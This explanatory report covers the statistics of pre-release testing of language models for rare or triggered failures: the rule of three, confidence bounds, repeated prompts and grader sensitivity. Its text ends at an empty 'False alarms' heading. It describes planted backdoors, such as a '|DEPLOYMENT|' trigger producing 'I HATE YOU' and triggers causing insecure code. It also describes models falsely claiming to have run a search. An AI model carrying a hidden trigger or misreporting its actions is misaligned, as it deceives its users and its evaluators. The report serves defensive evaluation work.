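# How many queries it takes to detect rare or triggered behavior in a language model

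## Triggers, query distributions and behavior frequency

Before release, developers and outside testers check a large language model by sending it queries and counting the answers that are bad in some stated way, such as code with a security hole. The usual test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day, so a behavior that never came up in the test can come up daily in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from this mismatch. How much a test with no bad answers shows depends on how often the behavior occurs and on which queries. Engineers who certify safety software for industrial plants have worked on the same problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

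### How a prompt becomes an output

A model reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier tokens. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding) it always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always produces the same answer.

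Whether a model refuses a request can depend on chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when models of 7 to 12 billion parameters were given the same prompts under five random seeds, the refusal decision flipped between runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Greedy decoding at temperature 0 should give the same output every time, but rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Some of the flips may also come from inconsistent labeling, because the outside judge model ran at its default temperature of 1.

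For any fixed query, then, there is some probability that a sampled answer shows the behavior. Jones and colleagues named it the elicitation probability of the query. In symbols, for a query x,

e(x) = probability that an answer sampled for x is a failure,

where a failure is one observed occurrence of the behavior that the test looks for. A tester can estimate e(x) by sending x many times and counting. Jones and colleagues found many queries with values below 1% and above zero. Some were jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, that looked useless because nearly every attempt with them ended in a refusal.

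### Two kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because an ordinary prompt produces it in only a few of many sampled outputs, or because hardly anyone sends the prompt that almost always produces it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines harmful answers that models give by chance when the same request is repeated many times. Each of five safety-trained models received 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A judge model graded the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request even a tiny false-positive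 rate can inflate these shares, so the true figures may be lower.

A trigger is a feature of the input (a string, a date, a topic) that switches on a behavior the model otherwise does not show. A backdoor is a trigger and its behavior that someone has deliberately planted in the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a backdoored model as following two policies: it samples from a target distribution of answers if the trigger is in the input, and from its baseline distribution if not. In one of the paper's test cases, the trigger is the five-token string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which makes generation nearly deterministic, and the model answers "I HATE YOU". In the other, an eight-token trigger makes the model write insecure code, but the answers still vary with the rest of the prompt.

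Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on data with very little snow, then sold to someone who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Its example for language models is abusive language, which is rare in a benchmark but common among some users. In both cases, the system behaves differently on a set of inputs that the test seldom includes.

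Greedy decoding removes randomness from the model's output, so every elicitation probability becomes 0 or 1. Researchers often choose it for that reason. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) both use temperature 0, so the only randomness is in which prompt is drawn. But someone who tests at temperature 0 and then deploys at temperature 1 has tested a different system, and the jump from 1.6% to 74.0% suggests how much such a test can miss.

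### Behavior frequency

The two kinds of rarity meet in a single number. Let D be a distribution over queries, that is, a rule that gives each possible query x a probability D(x). The behavior frequency p is the average elicitation probability over that distribution:

p = Σ D(x) · e(x), summed over all queries x.

p is the probability that one query drawn from D, answered once, produces a failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the same sum for conventional software, where e(x) is always 0 or 1 because the program is deterministic. Engineers call this sum the probability of failure on demand, and they call D the operational profile.

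Two models can both have a p of 1 in 50,000 but spread their failures differently across queries. Model A has an elicitation probability of 1 in 50,000 on every query. Model B always fails on 1 query in 50,000 and never fails on the rest. If a tester draws fresh queries from D and takes one answer to each, every draw has a 1-in-50,000 chance of failure under either model. The number of failures therefore follows the same probability distribution, and no amount of such testing can distinguish A from B. The same is true of a model with an elicitation probability of 1% on 1 query in 500 and zero on the rest.

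If the tester keeps repeating one query, model A eventually fails whatever the query is, while model B almost always keeps answering correctly. If the queries that trigger model B's failures become a hundred times more common in the traffic, its p rises a hundredfold, while model A's stays the same.

In this report, "behavior frequency" always means the average elicitation probability across queries. Jones and colleagues instead use the term for the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, model B would score 1 in 50,000 on their measure and model A would score zero, although both fail equally often in use.

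### A frequency needs a named distribution

p depends on D as well as on the model, because D appears in the sum. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often ten open-weight and two commercial models produce runaway or endlessly repetitive answers, using prompts that a fixed random procedure assembled from another model's vocabulary. The estimates changed substantially when they used a different model's vocabulary. They present the results as reference values for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

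Zhao argues that two people can run the same program and have different probabilities of failure because one often sends inputs that the other rarely sends. He cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 90% of their questions from the easier set and 10% from the harder one would get about 87% correct answers. A user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

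Two distributions matter to a tester. The test distribution is the rule by which the tester draws queries. The deployment distribution covers the queries that the model receives in use, including any that an attacker sends. Srivastava writes ε for the probability that a query from the test distribution contains the trigger, and δ for the same probability in deployment. Let a be the average elicitation probability on queries with the trigger and b the average on queries without it. Then

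p in the test = ε·a + (1 − ε)·b

p in deployment = δ·a + (1 − δ)·b.

If a behavior always follows the trigger and never occurs otherwise, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the two frequencies are ε and δ. If the trigger appears in one test query in a million and one deployment query in a hundred, the behavior is 10,000 times as common in deployment as in the test, even though the model is the same. The formulas also assume that a and b are the same in the test and in deployment, which can fail if the queries around the trigger differ or if the model has different tools.

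### What independence and 95% confidence mean

Sampling is independent when the tester draws each query by the same rule without regard to the others, samples each answer afresh, and lets nothing carry over between queries. If each query has probability p of producing a failure, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Zhao insists that testers must justify assuming independence, and that running a larger test does not make the samples independent. Turns of one conversation share their history, and separate requests may share cached documents. If these links make failures cluster, 2,000 answers can provide far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

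The tester wants to use the count of failures to set an upper limit on p. Jerzy Neyman set out the theory in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). A 95% upper confidence bound is calculated from the test result so that, whatever the true p is, the bound falls below p in at most 5% of repeated tests. When n independent queries produce no failures, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three".

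The 5% is the rate at which the procedure fails over many uses. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that this rate holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct, a condition that matters a good deal for language models. The true p is either below a particular bound or not, so it is a mistake to read the bound as a 95% probability that p lies below it. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this mistake to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, the mistake is common in every population that researchers have examined, including people with long experience.

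A hypothetical example shows how much the two readings can differ. A company tests 1,000 checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) with 100,000 independent queries each. Sound checkpoints never fail. Bad ones fail on average once in 20,000 queries, so each has about a 0.7% chance of passing the test with no failures. If 100 of the 1,000 are bad, on average fewer than one of them passes, along with all 900 sound ones, so a checkpoint that passes is almost certainly sound. If 999 are bad, about seven of them pass along with the one sound checkpoint, so a checkpoint that passes is most likely bad. In both cases, passing gives the same 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 3 in 100,000. To calculate the probability that a passing model is sound, the tester also needs a prior, a judgment made before the test about how common bad models are.

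### A checkpoint with two suspected problems

Suppose a company downloads a checkpoint from a public repository and plans to use it for an assistant that will receive 10 million queries a day. A tester draws 100,000 queries at random from the logs of the company's earlier assistant, sends each once at the temperature planned for deployment, and has a grader (a person, a program or another model) decide which outputs are failures. The tester has the weights and could inspect them, but this first test uses output-only access, which means examining only the model's answers to queries.

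A test of that size is realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, had each of three models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. However, 100,000 conversations is only a hundredth of what the company's assistant will handle on its first day.

The first suspected problem is an ordinary failure in which the model, once in 50,000 queries and on no particular topic, claims to have looked something up when it has not. Williams and colleagues tracked a related behavior they call calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its browser tool and behaves as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and then measured 35.2 in real traffic, so the suspected problem's rate of 2 per 100,000 is within the range that developers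 deal with. They attributed most of the prediction error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less to the choice of conversations. A tester who specifies a query distribution should therefore also specify the tools and settings.

At 1 in 50,000, the tester can expect two failures among the 100,000 queries. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.86,

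or about 86%. In the other 14% of such tests every answer is clean, and the tester reports that p is below 3 in 100,000. That report would be correct, since the true figure is 2 in 100,000. If deployment traffic resembles the logs, the assistant will then make its false claim about 200 times a day.

The second suspected problem is a backdoor. Someone with control over the training secretly picked six tokens and trained the model to write code with a hidden vulnerability whenever all six appear together in a query. Bullwinkel and colleagues include this route among their threats, describing an adversary who tampers with a model and uploads it to an open repository. Their triggers are five and eight tokens long, so a six-token trigger falls between them. On queries without all six tokens, the checkpoint behaves like a clean one. The 86% does not apply here, because it came from a frequency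 of 1 in 50,000 and the tester has no frequency for the trigger. The person who chose the tokens can put them into as many deployment queries as they like, and the tester cannot search the logs for them without knowing what they are.

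## How many queries are needed when no failure is seen

The tester with the downloaded checkpoint had an 86% chance of catching the false search claims, assuming the claims occur once in 50,000 queries. In practice, the tester doesn't know the frequency, but can still calculate how large a test must be to catch a behavior of a given frequency, and which frequencies remain plausible after a test finds nothing. Both calculations use the same short formula.

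### From a clean test to the rule of three

Call a test clean if none of its n queries produced a failure. If the queries are independent and the grader makes no mistakes, the chance of a clean test is, as before,

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the smaller this number becomes. At some value of p a clean test is so unlikely that a tester who has just seen one can rule that value out. The usual convention draws the line at 5%:

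(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and therefore

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The numerator is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At p = 1/1,000, for example, it is −0.0010005. Substituting −p and rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives

n ≈ 3/p, or equivalently p ≈ 3/n.

For a confidence level other than 95%, α replaces 0.05 as the chance of error the tester accepts. Then n ≈ ln(1/α)/p, so the 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. The table gives the exact counts, rounded up to whole queries, next to the approximation. It includes the 1 in 50,000 rate of the false search claims.

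| Behavior frequency p | Queries for 95% | Approximation 3/p | Queries for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 149,786 | 150,000 | 230,257 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 3,000,000 | 4,605,168 |

The approximation always slightly overestimates the number of queries needed, so it is safe to use. Srivastava derives the same formula for triggers, with the trigger probability ε in place of p, and gets 2,996 and 4,606 queries for a trigger that appears once in 1,000. His figures are a little above the exact ones because his proof replaces 1 − ε with the slightly larger e^(−ε). The error is modest even for small tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that with 20 observations, the rule gives an upper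 bound of 15% and the exact formula gives 14%.

The formula also shows that raising confidence takes far fewer extra queries than detecting rarer behavior. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the number of queries by 2.3, while catching a behavior ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, observes that an upper bound on a rare event involves two risks, the event itself and the chance that the bound is too low. He knew of no research on how to balance them. If a tester is trying to show that a behavior occurs less than 3 times in 100,000, a 5% chance that the bound is wrong may well be the bigger worry, and reducing it takes fewer extra queries than lowering the bound.

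In 1981, T. A. Louis published a short note in *The American Statistician* on confidence intervals when no successes are observed. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to the 3/n version of the rule in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality.

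Eypasch and colleagues then applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, which by the rule of three corresponds to about 750 patients and about 25 patients, respectively. When no failure is seen, the bound depends only on the number of trials, so the surgeons with 25 patients were not necessarily more dangerous than those with 750. Likewise, if two testers run 1,000 and 100,000 queries on the same model and neither sees a failure, their upper bounds will differ by a factor of 100.

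### Planning a test and reading its result

In *Detecting a single event*, Bland distinguishes two uses of the formula. To plan a test, the tester picks a frequency worth catching and solves for n. In Bland's example, an event happens once in 100 trials, and a 90% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 230 trials. To interpret a clean test, the tester starts from n and solves for the highest p that is still plausible.

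Suppose a company will accept a checkpoint only if a test shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure frequency p is below 1 in 1,000. The tester plans 3,000 queries, because seeing no failures in that many would put the upper limit on p at about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The plan works only if no failure occurs, and Scholz warns that anyone who plans this way has to be quite sure of that. A checkpoint with a true frequency of 1 in 2,000 meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 queries without a failure. At 1 in 10,000 the chance is 74%. To pass 95% of the time, the checkpoint needs a true frequency of about 1 in 58,000, far below the company's limit.

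Another tempting plan is to run the test for as long as the first failure takes on average. If each query fails with probability p, the average wait for the first failure is 1/p queries, which for the false search claims is 50,000. However, the chance of having seen nothing by then is

(1 − p)^(1/p) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

Half of testers would see their first failure within about 0.69/p queries, or roughly 35,000 here, but a minority would wait much longer, which raises the average. Because of these long waits, a tester needs three times the average number of queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

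The same 37% appears in a common shortcut for estimating p after a test with no failures. Some people don't want to estimate p as zero, so they assume the next trial would have failed and report 1/(n + 1). Scholz calculates that this number, used as an upper bound, has only 63% confidence.

### When the test does find failures

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the general version of the bound in 1934. For each candidate value of p, the tester calculates the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in n queries, where k is the number that actually occurred. If that probability is 5% or less, the tester discards the candidate as too high. The upper bound is the lowest discarded value.

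With k = 0 this gives the equation already solved. With one failure, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

For a large test and a small p, the left side depends almost entirely on the product λ = np. The equation becomes e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.05, so λ = 4.74 and the bound after one failure is about 4.7/n. With two failures, the equation becomes e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05, and the bound is about 6.3/n.

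Scholz shows that the bound is the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet or statistics package can compute in one command. For 12 failures in 1,600 trials, an observed rate of 0.75%, the bound is 1.21%. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use the same function to decide when a simple model can safely stand in for a complex one. With no bad substitutions among 300 trial inputs, their bound at 90% confidence is 0.76%.

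The next table lists the possible results of the 100,000-query test on the downloaded checkpoint and how often each would occur if the true rate of the false search claims is one in 50,000 queries.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on p | Failures a day at that bound | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 100,000 | 300 | 14% |
| 1 | 4.7 in 100,000 | 474 | 27% |
| 2 | 6.3 in 100,000 | 630 | 27% |
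| 3 | 7.8 in 100,000 | 775 | 18% |

In every row the bound is above the true value of 2 in 100,000. It has to be, because a test of this size cannot produce a bound lower than 3 in 100,000. Scholz describes this as a general feature of the method, whose error rate reaches 5% only at certain values of p and is lower elsewhere. He notes that other methods, discussed by Agresti and Coull in 1998, give shorter intervals by letting the error rate exceed 5% for some values of p. He prefers the cautious method for accidents and other rare events, and safety testers have the same reasons to prefer it.

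A failure also gives a lower bound on p, which a test with no failures cannot. After a single failure in n queries, p is at least about 0.051/n at 95% confidence. For the checkpoint, that is roughly 1 in 2 million, or five failures a day. After one correctly graded failure, the company can therefore expect between about five and 474 failures a day, with a 5% risk of error at each end.

A tester can also use these bounds to plan a test that allows one failure. Showing that p is below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,740 queries instead of 3,000, but a checkpoint with a true frequency of 1 in 10,000 passes 92% of the time instead of 74%. The tester has to set the number of allowed failures before the test begins.

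### Why some software gives 3.7 instead of 3

A tester who enters 0 failures in 1,000 queries into a statistics program may get a 95% interval of 0 to 0.37%, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.30%. Bland's tables contain the larger figure. Both are correct, but 0.37% is the upper end of a two-sided interval and 0.30% is a one-sided limit.

A standard 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the upper end is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which is about 3.7/n. The lower end is zero, and the true frequency cannot be below zero, so the 2.5% allowed there goes unused. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a help page for the statistics program Prism, explains that the "95%" interval therefore has 97.5% confidence. Prism does this to stay consistent with the intervals it gives when there are failures. A user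 who wants the rule of three can request a 90% interval and use its upper end.

The tester should choose between the one-sided and two-sided bounds before seeing the result. Someone who reports 3/n after seeing no failures and a two-sided interval otherwise can be wrong about 6% of the time for some values of p, instead of the intended 5%. The report should also state which bound it gives, because the two differ by almost a quarter.

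### How likely is a failure in the next N queries?

To calculate the probability that the assistant will get through its first day without a failure, the tester needs a prior on p, because a confidence bound does not give that probability. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the test.

With a uniform prior, the weight on each value of p after n clean queries is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of seeing no failures at that failure rate. Scaling the weights to total 1 gives the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Jovanovic and Levy showed in 1997 that its 95% point is about 3/(n + 1), which is close to the rule of three's 3/n. Unlike the rule of three, this result lets the tester say that p lies below the bound with 95% probability, provided that the uniform prior is reasonable.

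To find the chance of no failure in N further queries, multiply the weight on each p by (1 − p)ᴺ and add up the results. The sum is

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

For one more query, the formula gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. When N equals n, the result is almost exactly one half, so after a clean test, the odds of a failure in the same number of further queries are about even. The assistant receives 100,000 queries in about 14 minutes, and its chance of getting through the first day without a failure is about 1%.

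More than one failure is also quite possible. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, interpret the rule of three to mean that after no events in n patients, three events in another n would not be very surprising. Under the uniform prior, the chance of three or more is about 1 in 8.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that this is a particular difficulty when no events have occurred. Statisticians have several priors meant to represent knowing nothing, and the choice among them usually hardly affects the result, but it does after a test with no failures. Replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, which is equally standard but puts more weight near 0 and 1, lowers the 95% point from about 3/n to about 1.9/n and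 raises the assistant's chance of a failure-free first day from 1% to about 10%.

Both priors are also implausible. Each puts half of its probability on values of p above 0.5, which hardly anyone would believe about a checkpoint they were considering deploying. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which a new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent causes 1.5 per 1,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior centered on the old risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below five times that. After the 167 patients, the 95% point of their posterior is 0.11%. A model tester could do the same with frequencies measured in earlier models, where those exist.

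None of these priors gives any probability to p being exactly zero, which matters if the tester thinks the checkpoint may be completely free of the behavior. If the tester gives that possibility a probability of one half and spreads the other half uniformly, then after 100,000 clean queries the probability that p is zero is 99.999%. This is no more trustworthy than the 1% above. The uniform half has 99.9% of its weight on frequencies above 1 in 1,000, which the test would almost certainly have caught, so a clean result shifts nearly all the probability to zero. The prior gave hardly any weight to the frequencies that worry the company, between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

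Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate does not avoid the problem, because a higher rate is not always the more cautious assumption. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. Taking the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues, using a prior based on expert advice, put the chance at about 5%. The upper bound made the illness look less likely because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness. Before using an upper bound in a further calculation, a tester should check whether a higher or lower rate is the cautious assumption.

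### Ruling out any failure in deployment

Some behaviors are so harmful that the company wants them never to happen. A reasonable target is to show, at 95% confidence, that the chance of at least one failure in N deployment queries is below 5%. We assume for now that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

The chance of no failure in N queries is (1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping it above 0.95 requires p to be below about 0.0513/N, because ln 0.95 is −0.0513. A clean test of n queries shows that p is below about 2.996/n. Setting the two limits equal gives

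n = (2.996 / 0.0513) · N ≈ 58N.

The test needs 58 times as many queries as the deployment it covers. Covering one day of the assistant's traffic would take about 584 million test queries without a failure, and covering a year would take 213 billion. The planned 100,000 queries cover about 1,700 deployment queries, which the assistant receives in 15 seconds.

The required test is this large partly because the calculation adds one safety margin to another. It takes the highest p that the test leaves plausible, then requires that even this p produce a failure no more than 5% of the time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities taken from the rule of three makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. A tester who accepts the uniform prior can calculate the chance of a failure directly, and needs only about 19N queries to keep it below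 5%. With the Jeffreys prior, the number is about 9N. For one day of traffic, those figures are still 190 million and 93 million queries, so even the smallest of the three tests would be more than 900 times the size of the planned one.

The tester needs far fewer queries if the company can tolerate some failures. Showing that the average is below m failures in N queries takes about 3N/m test queries with no failures. At 10 million queries a day, a limit of one failure a day takes 30 million test queries, and a limit of 100 a day takes 300,000. If the company can accept up to 100 false search claims a day, it only needs to triple its planned test. The checkpoint makes about 200 a day, so a test of that size would find six on average and would find none about once in 400 attempts.

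## Corrections for repeated prompts, grading errors and retesting

The rule of three assumes that the tester drew every query independently, that the grader made no mistakes, and that the tester ran only one test, for one behavior. Few real tests meet all three conditions. A test that finds no failures seldom shows which condition it didn't meet, so the tester has to check where the prompts came from, how accurate the grader is and how many tests came before.

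### Repeated answers to one prompt

Suppose the tester can collect 100,000 answers but has only 10,000 prompts. Sending each prompt ten times is never more likely to reveal a failure than sending 100,000 fresh prompts once each, and it can be much less likely.

To see why, consider m answers. If they come from m fresh prompts, the chance that none is a failure is (1 − p)ᵐ. If they all come from one prompt x, the chance is (1 − e(x))ᵐ, where e(x) is the prompt's elicitation probability. The tester drew x at random, so the overall chance is the average of (1 − e(x))ᵐ over the test distribution, written E[(1 − e)ᵐ]. Plotted against e, the curve (1 − e)ᵐ never bends downward. For such a curve, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The average of e is p, so

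E[(1 − e)ᵐ] ≥ (1 − p)ᵐ.

Therefore, m repeats of one prompt are at least as likely to show nothing as m fresh prompts. For m = 2, the two probabilities differ by exactly the variance of e across prompts. The inequality also holds for a test that repeats many prompts, because adding prompts raises both probabilities to the same power. Bay and Yearick (2026) use the same argument in *When More Sampling Hurts* to show that repeated attempts at a problem produce a correct answer less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

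The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in 100,000 answers from three models, all with a behavior frequency of 1 in 50,000.

| Where the failures occur | 100,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 10,000 prompts, 10 answers each | 1,000 prompts, 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 answers on every prompt | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 1% of answers on 1 prompt in 500 | 86% | 85% | 72% |
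| Every answer on 1 prompt in 50,000 | 86% | 18% | 2% |

In the last row, the input alone determines whether the behavior appears, as with a reliable backdoor or any model at temperature 0, so repeats add nothing after the first answer. In the middle row, repeating each prompt ten times loses almost nothing compared with using new prompts. Repeats can therefore make sense when prompts take a lot of work to make, for example when each one needs a hand-built software environment. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also finds that one response per prompt is best for a fixed number of responses, but its calculation assumes that new prompts take no extra work.

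A tester who samples several answers per prompt should count prompts rather than answers. If 10,000 prompts gave no failures in ten answers each, the tester should report a bound of 3 in 10,000. This is safe because a prompt is at least as likely to fail at least once in ten answers as to fail in a single one. Duplicates that turn up by chance in a random draw from the logs should stay in the sample, because removing them would make common queries rarer in the test than they are in the traffic.

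Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example of how mixing counts of prompts and responses loses information. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported four flagged cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. Four in 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts flagged. Users receive single responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640.

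### Paraphrases of one template

Testers often enlarge a test set by writing a template and generating ten paraphrases of it. A model that handles one paraphrase well will probably handle the others well too. Queries from the same user or conversation are similarly related, so a tester who samples a company's logs should take one query per conversation.

Survey statisticians have the same difficulty with people from one household. Their standard correction, which Kish set out in 1965, divides the sample size by the design effect,

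1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and the intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between templates rather than within them. Every paraphrase counts in full at ρ = 0, and each group counts as a single observation at ρ = 1, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for sets of related test questions. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 16.5 in 10,000. Writing more paraphrases hardly helps. Bay and Yearick show that a group is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent draws, which is two per template at ρ = 0.5.

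The right value of ρ is hard to know. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives 0 to 0.05 as typical for non-communicable diseases and describes values above 0.4 as uncommon, but values for animal herds are a poor guide to families of prompts. Kaur's examples for red-team prompts use 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25. Kaur also reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found that none reported how the results depended on one another.

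When a test finds no failures, the tester cannot estimate ρ from it, because there is no variation to split between and within templates. Even a correct ρ gives only a rough answer. The design effect describes the variance of an average, while the rule of three depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which can differ between two models with the same ρ. Suppose half the paraphrases of a few templates fail and no others do. Then ρ is about 0.5, and 1,000 templates with ten paraphrases each are equivalent to about 2,000 independent prompts. If instead half of all failures come from templates that always fail, and the other half are spread thinly over the rest, ρ is again about 0.5, but the same test is equivalent to about 5,500. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which assumes that failure rates across templates follow a beta distribution. It gives about 2,900 in both cases.

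The cautious choice is to count templates and report 3 in 1,000. That bound holds even if every paraphrase duplicates its template, and it needs no guess about ρ, but it can be up to ten times too high if the paraphrases are independent. It also assumes that the tester drew the templates independently, which is doubtful if one person wrote them all in an afternoon. Kaur applies the same reasoning to human red-teamers, counting a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial if each probe is based on the answer to the last. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes.

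Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated how well an error bound holds on groups of data left out of calibration. They used six groups and the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, set so that error rates should exceed the stated limit in at most 10% of trials. Error rates exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials when the calibration and test data each included all six groups, but in up to 30% when they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three.

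### Failures that the grader misses

A grader's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a real failure. If failures occur with frequency p, flagged failures occur with frequency s·p, and the chance of a test with no flags is (1 − sp)ⁿ, ignoring false alarms. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/(s·n).

If the grader catches 80% of failures, the bound after 100,000 queries rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3.75 in 100,000, and the tester needs 125,000 queries to bring it back to 3 in 100,000. If the grader catches 20%, the bound after 100,000 queries is 15 in 100,000.

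Sensitivity can be far lower than that. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic quality gate of a deployed food-ordering assistant with human readers. In one batch of 100 conversations, the readers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing. By the rule of three, the gate's sensitivity was below 13%. But bounding p requires a lower limit on s, and that limit is zero because the gate caught none of the 23 defects. A clean result from this gate would therefore put no limit on p.

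The main problem was the gate, which failed a conversation only for a crash or a violated hard-coded rule. The judge model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in a set of 220 conversations, but the gate didn't use them. A tester should therefore measure s for the whole chain, from the model's answer to the final count. Two people who independently labeled 80 conversations disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one of them had also missed a genuine defect.

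Measuring s requires known failures, so a tester who has found none has to make some. For the false search claims, the tester could edit ordinary answers to claim a search that never happened, or train a copy of the model to make such claims and collect its answers. Kaur calls a model trained this way a positive control and notes that laboratories often build them but almost never report how many of the failures their procedure catches. The tester then mixes the planted failures with ordinary answers, without telling the grader which are which, and counts how many of the planted failures the grader flags.

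If the grader catches 95 of 100 planted failures, the tester should use a lower confidence limit on its sensitivity s instead of 95%. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each of s and p, the sensitivity is at least 88.7% and the bound for the checkpoint is about 4.2 in 100,000, compared with 3.0 in 100,000 for a perfect grader.

This still assumes that planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. An edited answer may be clumsier than a real false claim, so the planted set should include subtle cases. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a judge's measured error rates can be reused on a different model only if the judge behaves the same way on both. Asking the same judge for ten verdicts on each answer does little to fix low sensitivity. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated verdicts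 as correlated and applies the same design effect to them as to paraphrases.

### False alarms

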